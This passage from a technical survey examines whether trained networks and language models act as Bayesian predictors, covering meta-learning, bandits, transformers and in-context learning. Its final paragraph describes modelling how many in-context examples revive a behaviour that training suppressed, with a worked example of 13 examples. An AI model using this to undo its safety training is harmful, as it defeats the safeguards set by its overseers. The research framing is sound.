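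The networks were LSTMs with an input layer and an output layer, 32 units wide for prediction and 256 for bandits. The predictors trained on log loss. The bandit agents trained on reward, with a method that adjusts the policy directly instead of learning action values. The researchers trained ten networks for each task and tested them on 500 episodes.

The exact bandit player used Gittins indices. An arm's index is a score that depends only on that arm's record and includes the value of learning more about the arm. The player pulls the arm with the highest index. This rule is optimal for endless play with discounted rewards, so the benchmark is slightly approximate for 20 pulls.

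Mikulik and colleagues compared the trained networks with the exact solutions, using forecasts for the prediction tasks and reward for the bandits, where several policies can be equally good. On both measures the two were almost indistinguishable. Networks with different starting weights behaved differently early in training and then converged on the same behavior. Networks without recurrence did much worse when they could see only a few recent steps. Extending the window to the length of the episode made up nearly all the difference on some tasks, but on others performance levelled off before that.

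They also asked whether the networks compute their answers the same way as the Bayesian agents. One state machine simulates another if each state of the second has a counterpart in the first, and the same inputs take corresponding states to corresponding states and produce the same outputs. The researchers trained a small network to translate the states of one agent into those of the other, then measured the error in the translated states and in the outputs produced from them.

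The Bayesian agent simulated the trained network well, with small errors on both measures. When the network simulated the Bayesian agent, the translated states sometimes produced noticeably wrong outputs. The researchers suspect that the network's memory isn't minimal, and that it uses separate states for some histories that the Bayesian agent represents with one. A translation can merge those states but can't separate them again. As with the coin predictors, training doesn't penalize extra states, so the result is compatible with optimal behavior.

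In a control on the bandit tasks, the states of untrained networks often translated into Bayesian states about as accurately as those of trained networks. This is probably because a large random network maps almost every history to a different memory state, from which a flexible translator can recover the counts. Finding the Bayesian state in a network's memory is therefore weak evidence that training put it there, and the errors in the network's outputs are more informative.

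### Does reward alone produce a Bayesian memory?

A predictor must remember everything that affects its forecasts, whereas an agent trained on reward only has to remember what affects its choices. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this matters by comparing two recurrent agents with the same layer sizes. In the first, reward trains the whole network. In the second, reward trains only the part that chooses actions, and the memory is trained only to predict the next observation and reward, with a penalty that keeps it compact.

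The researchers used six classes of task and trained at least five agents of each type. Both types had a narrow layer, the bottleneck, between memory and action. The researchers repeated the simulation test on the bottleneck, using episodes played by the exact agent. The table gives the mean squared error, in hundredths, of translating the exact agent's beliefs into the bottleneck's states. A high error suggests that the bottleneck keeps distinctions that the exact agent doesn't need.

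| Task | Reward only | Memory trained on prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.4 | 0.8 |
| Two-armed bandit whose arms change | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Moving tiger | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| Oracle bandit | 51.3 | 2.3 |
| Cart with a hidden goal | 30.5 | 13.2 |

On most tasks, both agents earned close to the optimal reward, so the reward-trained agents had learned to act well without learning the minimal Bayesian memory. This agrees with Mikulik and colleagues. On two tasks, the reward-trained agents also acted worse. In one of these, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agent can give up some reward to listen, but what it hears is right only 70% of the time and the tiger sometimes moves.

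The other was the oracle bandit, which lasts six rounds. One of ten arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. An eleventh arm, the oracle, pays a tenth of the winning arm's number, so a reward of 0.3 means that arm 3 is the winner. The best policy pulls the oracle once and the winning arm five times. The reward-trained agents learned to pull the oracle but didn't consistently pull the winning arm afterward.

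The comparison doesn't isolate prediction, however, because only the predictive agents had the penalty for compactness. When Kuo and colleagues removed the penalty, translating the predictive agents' bottleneck into Bayesian beliefs on the oracle bandit gave an error of 24.4 hundredths, compared with 6.5 for reward alone and 0.08 for the full method. Training the memory on reward as well as prediction brought no consistent benefit. The full method clearly worked better on the hard tasks, but prediction alone doesn't explain the improvement.

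### Transformers that learn to act in context

Transformers can also learn to act in new tasks from the record of past actions and rewards in their input. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the methods for training them to do this into supervised methods, which imitate target actions, and reinforcement learning methods. This division closely matches Algorithms 2 and 3.

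The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which Jonathan Lee and colleagues introduced in 2023, closely resembles Algorithm 2. It takes a record of actions and rewards as input and learns, by minimizing log loss, to predict the best action for the hidden task. Unlike in Algorithm 2, another policy can collect the records. This doesn't create delusions as long as the task is also hidden from that policy, as when the policy acts at random. In theory, with enough capacity and unlimited data, DPT performs Thompson sampling.

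*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests whether trained models act as Thompson samplers in practice, using three kinds of bandit. A Thompson sampler's action probabilities depend only on sufficient statistics, such as the number of pulls and the total reward of each arm. The researchers took 5,000 records and either sorted the entries by reward or replaced each arm's rewards with values close to their average. Neither change should matter to a Thompson sampler, but DPT's action probabilities shifted systematically in every test. Redesigning the transformer to ignore order removed the effect of sorting, but not the effect of replacing the rewards.

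These results rule out exact posterior sampling, but they don't show that the departures from it are large. With 5,000 records, even a small systematic shift gives a tiny p-value, and some of the reported p-values were below $10^{-300}$.

In their second test, a model extends the record with its own predicted actions and rewards. These predictions add no new information, so a posterior sampler's action probabilities, averaged over many such continuations, should not change. DPT doesn't predict rewards, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that do. The first, DPT′, learns to predict the best action and its reward, and it failed the test every time.

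But even a perfect learner should fail with those labels. In the two-arm problem, it would simulate either a risky pull that pays 1 or a safe pull that pays 0.6, with equal odds. It would never simulate a risky pull that pays 0, because its labels come from someone who knows the task. It would choose the risky arm with certainty after the simulated risky pull and with probability one half after the safe one, so its average probability of choosing the risky arm would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. *Shaking the foundations* describes the same confusion of expert and agent.

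The other variant, GDPT, is a fairer test because it learns from the records of Thompson samplers, which don't know the task. It failed in all but two settings, even though it earned nearly as much as Thompson sampling on bandits with normally distributed rewards. Mikulik and colleagues had relied on reward to compare bandit policies, but GDPT shows that an agent can earn about as much reward as a Bayesian one without updating its action probabilities as a Bayesian would.

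## In-context learning in transformers as Bayesian prediction

In every experiment so far, researchers sampled the tasks. Large language models instead train on books, websites and computer code, yet they can often learn an unfamiliar task from a few examples in their input, without any change to their weights. Ortega and colleagues' argument can explain this in-context learning only if ordinary text can take the place of sampled tasks.

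### Where the tasks come from

The earlier argument about spontaneous meta-learning, Ortega and colleagues' term for meta-learning from a single endless stream, gives some reason to think it can. The task there is the state the source is in when the predictor returns to a given memory state. In a stream of text, for example, the source might have just begun a recipe or a court ruling. Ortega and colleagues connect the lack of control over what such a predictor learns to an open problem in AI safety, the emergence of undesirable properties during training.

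Training a language model is closer to Algorithm 1 than to training on one endless stream. The transformer trains on log loss over separate stretches of text, by many authors on many subjects, and starts each stretch with an empty context. Genewein and colleagues (2025) therefore describe today's leading models as implicitly meta-trained on an unknown distribution of sources. They draw on Chan and colleagues (2022), who argued that natural language has many of the properties of a meta-learning dataset and that these properties drive in-context learning.

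As it stands, this description is hard to refute, because log loss on any text is lowest when the forecasts match the true probabilities, and many different mixtures of tasks can produce the same probabilities. For coin flips, de Finetti's theorem settles which mixture to use. If reordering the flips never changes a sequence's probability, however long the sequence, then the flips behave as if someone had first drawn a coin's bias and then flipped that coin repeatedly. The theorem doesn't apply to text, because reordering the words of a sentence changes its probability. The task behind a document could be its topic, its author or its language, and a Bayesian account of language models is testable only once someone specifies which.

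### Two accounts from 2021

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, did specify the tasks. In their model, each document has a hidden concept that determines how its text moves from one item to the next. A short biography, for example, goes from name to nationality to occupation. To predict a document's later sentences well, a predictor must infer the concept from the earlier ones. Their example prompt lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

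Such a prompt is an odd document, because real biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". These jumps could count as evidence for the wrong concept. To find out when they do, Xie and colleagues compare a wrong concept $\theta$ with the right one $\theta^*$ after a prompt $S_n$ of $n$ examples and a test input $x$:

$$r_n(\theta)=\frac1n\log\frac{P(S_n,x\mid\theta)}{P(S_n,x\mid\theta^*)}.$$

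The prompt multiplies the odds on the wrong concept by $\exp(n\,r_n(\theta))$, which goes to zero if $r_n$ settles at a negative value. They prove that this happens if each example carries more information about the concept than the unnatural jumps cancel. Suppose each example is 10 times as likely under the right concept, and each jump is 3 times as likely under the wrong one. Each example and its jump together multiply the odds on the right concept by $10/3$, so five examples multiply them by about 410. If the jumps were 20 times as likely under the wrong concept, extra examples would make the forecast worse.

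The proof assumes that the language model fits its training distribution exactly. Xie and colleagues also trained small transformers and LSTMs on synthetic documents with hidden concepts, and both learned in context. Accuracy improved with more examples and with longer ones. But larger models did better in context than smaller ones with the same training loss, which the theory does not explain. This may be because prompts that string unrelated examples together are rare in the training data. Li and Teng's result on rare tasks suggests that models with the same average loss can differ greatly on such prompts.

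*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann et al., 2021) introduces the prior-data fitted network (PFN), a transformer trained on artificial datasets to make fast Bayesian predictions for small datasets under a freely chosen prior. As in Algorithm 1, training samples a task first and uses log loss, but the network predicts hidden outputs in a dataset instead of the next symbol. The network receives no information about the order of the examples, so order can't affect its predictions.

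They tested PFNs on Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions. When the settings for properties such as smoothness are fixed, the exact forecast is known, and the PFN's averages and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from it. When the settings were unknown, no exact forecast was available, but the PFN had a lower log loss than both standard approximations. It was over 200 times faster than the one that picks a single best setting, and 1,000 to 8,000 times faster than the one that samples many settings. These comparisons exclude training, the computation that amortization does in advance.

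Parallel discovery seems to explain both works' similarity to the 2019 report better than direct influence does. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits Xie and colleagues with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning. Genewein and colleagues (2023) point out that Xie and colleagues do not connect their work to the theory of meta-learning, which explains why training on log loss should produce Bayesian inference. Müller and colleagues cite the 2019 report as related work that adapted amortized inference to sequences, but their proof extends a derivation from another line of research.

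### What a prompt can change

Genewein and colleagues (2025), by contrast, build directly on the 2019 report. If a trained network is a Bayesian predictor, then a prompt is extra evidence and can change the network's predictions only by updating its posterior. They trained a transformer and an LSTM on flips of coins whose biases were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, then tried to adapt each network to a narrower target distribution. One method searched all possible prefixes of six flips. Another, soft prompting, trained a prefix of six real-valued vectors that did not have to correspond to any flips. Other methods changed the network's weights.

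| Target | Best six flips | Six soft vectors | Changing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin with bias 0.2 | falls short | optimal | optimal with several methods |
| Even mixture of coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8 | falls short | falls short | optimal with some methods |

The counting rule for a coin of unknown bias explains the first row. After three tails, the forecast of heads is $1/5$, but three tails aren't enough, because a single head then raises the forecast to $1/3$. The prefix must also make the posterior so narrow that later flips hardly move it. After 98 flips with 19 heads, the forecast is again 0.2, and another head raises it only to 0.208. A long enough prefix of flips would work. The soft prefix has the same effect with only six vectors, because it can put the network's memory into states that no six flips produce.

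A longer prefix doesn't help when the target is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. The target predictor starts at 0.5 and should reach 0.765 after two heads. A prefix of three heads and three tails also gives a forecast of 0.5, but two more heads raise it only to 0.6, because the prefix has concentrated the posterior around a bias of 0.5, which neither target coin has. Under a uniform prior over biases, the posterior after $n$ flips always has a single peak and a variance of at most $1/(4n)$, so no prefix can produce separate peaks at 0.2 and 0.8. Changing the weights can produce both peaks because it changes the prior.

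Soft prefixes aren't sequences of flips, so this proof doesn't strictly cover them. In experiments they failed on the two coins, which agrees with the theory, even when the researchers lengthened the prefix to 25 vectors. Success with a soft prefix is weaker evidence of Bayesian inference, because soft prompting also brought an untrained transformer close to optimal prediction of the two-coin mixture, though its performance fell quickly after the 50 flips used for tuning.

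### The task-diversity threshold

In 2023, Raventós and colleagues reported a more serious difficulty. Transformers trained on a large enough set of tasks predict as though other tasks were possible too. They trained transformers on linear regression, where a task is a hidden list of weights and each example pairs an input with a weighted sum of the input's entries, plus noise. They drew $M$ tasks once from a broad distribution and trained only on those. The memorizing predictor, which has the lowest possible training loss, gives each of the $M$ tasks a prior probability of $1/M$ and excludes all others. The generalizing predictor uses the broad distribution as its prior.

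The transformers matched the memorizing predictor when $M$ was small and shifted to the generalizing one as $M$ grew. They could then handle new tasks, but were no longer Bayes-optimal for their training distribution. Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, also found that large transformers imitate the Bayesian predictor where it is tractable, but depart from it when they generalize to kinds of function absent from training.

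Other results agree with those for small $M$. *Universal priors* (2026) compares a transformer with the exact Bayesian estimator for training distributions built from 2, 5 or 10 priors, and finds that the difference is small relative to the estimator's regret. In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024), transformers also approximated the Bayesian predictor, but less easily as the number of dimensions and mixture components grew.

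A long list of tasks may not be worth memorizing. Suppose the list contains 1,000 coin biases spread between 0 and 1. After 100 flips of a roughly fair coin, its bias is still uncertain by about 0.05 in either direction, and around 100 of the listed biases fall within that range. Using the list would barely improve the forecast, but storing it would use up capacity. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft et al., 2025) explains the shift as this kind of trade-off between a strategy's loss and its complexity. This explanation keeps the Bayesian description of the transformer's forecasts but gives up the assumption that training finds the predictor with the lowest loss.

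Aswadi and colleagues tried to recover a trained network's prior directly. They call a transformer trained on task-first samples a Bayes-filtered transformer. Besides the coin of unknown bias, they applied their method of sampling continuations to regression with eight weights, draws from urns with 12 kinds of ball, and chains in which each of ten symbols depends on the one before. With four or eight training tasks, the recovered priors matched the list of tasks. As $M$ increased, the recovered posteriors moved from the memorizing predictor's towards the generalizing predictor's in all three families. For the urns, this shift did not show up when they compared only forecasts at the prompt length they used.

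They also found that, during training on 32 regression tasks, the transformer first came close to the generalizing predictor and later moved towards the memorizing one, which matches earlier work. So a transformer that generalizes at an intermediate $M$ may not have trained long enough to memorize.

On a regression prompt from outside the training tasks, the posterior that the method recovered matched neither predictor. Aswadi and colleagues could not determine whether the transformer follows some third rule there or its continuations fail to meet the conditions that the method requires.

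### The Bayes gap

Even a perfect Bayesian predictor makes errors when it has seen only a few examples, so a transformer's error doesn't by itself show how far the transformer is from Bayesian. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, separate the two sources of error. Let $f$ be the true value to predict, $D$ the examples in the prompt, $M$ the transformer's forecast and $M^*$ the posterior average of $f$. Then

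$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-M)^2\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(M-M^*)^2\big]}_{\text{Bayes gap}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f\mid D)\big]}_{\text{posterior variance}}.$$

In the two-coin example, let $f$ be the coin's true bias. After two heads, the posterior probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06 give a posterior variance of about 0.020, which no predictor can avoid. A network that forecasts 0.70 instead of 0.765 adds a Bayes gap of about 0.004. Better training can reduce this gap but not the posterior variance, which only more flips can reduce. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) also defines the Bayes gap for log loss, as the excess loss over the posterior predictive distribution.

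Wakayama and Suzuki bound the Bayes gap for a network trained on $N$ prompts of $p$ examples each. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

$$m^{-2\alpha/d}+\frac{m}{pN}+\frac1N,$$

where $m$ is the number of features the network computes from each example, $d$ is the number of dimensions of an example, and $\alpha$ measures how smoothly the Bayesian forecast depends on the prompt. More features allow a closer approximation but need more data. Because of the last term, the bound doesn't vanish with longer prompts alone, since each prompt covers only one task.

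This bound holds only for transformers with uniform attention, which average all the examples' features equally instead of learning how to weight them. Uniform attention suits tasks in which the order of examples carries no information, such as predicting coin flips and regression, but it suits text poorly. The bound also assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest loss on the sampled prompts, so it may not hold for the weights that gradient descent finds. Splitting the error into two kinds requires neither uniform attention nor this assumption about training.

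If training mixes several families of task, such as linear and nonlinear regression, the extra error from not knowing the family shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, provided that each example favours the right family on average. The remaining error is no larger than the worst-case error of the best method designed for that family.

To test the theory, they trained an ordinary GPT-2-style transformer on a mixture of linear and nonlinear regression tasks with a known exact solution. The Bayes gap generally fell as the number of prompts $N$ or their length $p$ increased. A formula combining $N$ and $p$ explained 91% of the variation in the gap, compared with 3% for $N$ alone and 2% for $p$ alone. After a few examples, the transformer's error approached that of a Bayesian predictor given the regression family in use. The trends extend beyond uniform attention, but the experiment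 doesn't show that the bound's exponents are right.

### Tests on language models

Nobody knows the exact Bayesian predictor for natural text, so researchers test language models for properties that any such predictor would share. In 2024 Falck and colleagues tested for the martingale property, which is also the idea behind Chen and colleagues' second test of bandit agents. It means that a model's own samples should leave its forecast unchanged on average. The two-coin mixture has this property. After two heads, its forecast for heads is 0.765. A third head would raise the forecast to 0.791 and a tail would lower it to 0.68, so the average, $0.765\times0.791+0.235\times0.68$, is still 0.765. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports that Falck and colleagues found that language models violate the property, and argued that the models' in-context learning is therefore not Bayesian.

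The models they tested are now old, and the conclusion is broader than the test supports. Any model that generates text symbol by symbol assigns consistent probabilities to all continuations, so its forecast for one particular future flip can't drift on average. The martingale test also requires the forecast to be the same for the next flip and all later flips, which follows only if order doesn't matter. An ideal Bayesian predictor for the switching coins would fail this test. After ten heads, it gives a head on the next flip a higher probability than a head 200 steps later, when the bias may have changed. A violation shows that a language model doesn't treat the examples as interchangeable draws from one fixed source. The model could still be using a mixture over more complicated sources, which is much harder to test.

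The test suits TabPFN better, because TabPFN's training prior treats the rows of a table as interchangeable. TabPFN is a widely used model for small tables of data, built on Müller and colleagues' method. According to Aswadi and colleagues, tests of a relaxed version of the martingale property on TabPFN have been inconclusive because they need an enormous number of sampled continuations. It is also unknown whether Aswadi and colleagues' own method of recovering priors works on language models.

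Another approach is to measure how quickly examples change a model's behavior. Wakayama and Suzuki describe work from 2025 in which Arora and colleagues modelled in-context learning curves as repeated Bayesian updates, and used them to predict how many examples bring back a behavior that training had suppressed. As with the coins, if training lowers the odds on a behavior to one in a million and each example triples them, 13 examples are enough to make the behavior more likely than not. A learning curve of this shape doesn't prove that the model computes a posterior, since other mechanisms could produce it. But the Bayesian account does predict that lowering a behavior's prior probability increases the number of examples needed to bring it back, and doesn't prevent its return unless the probability falls to zero.
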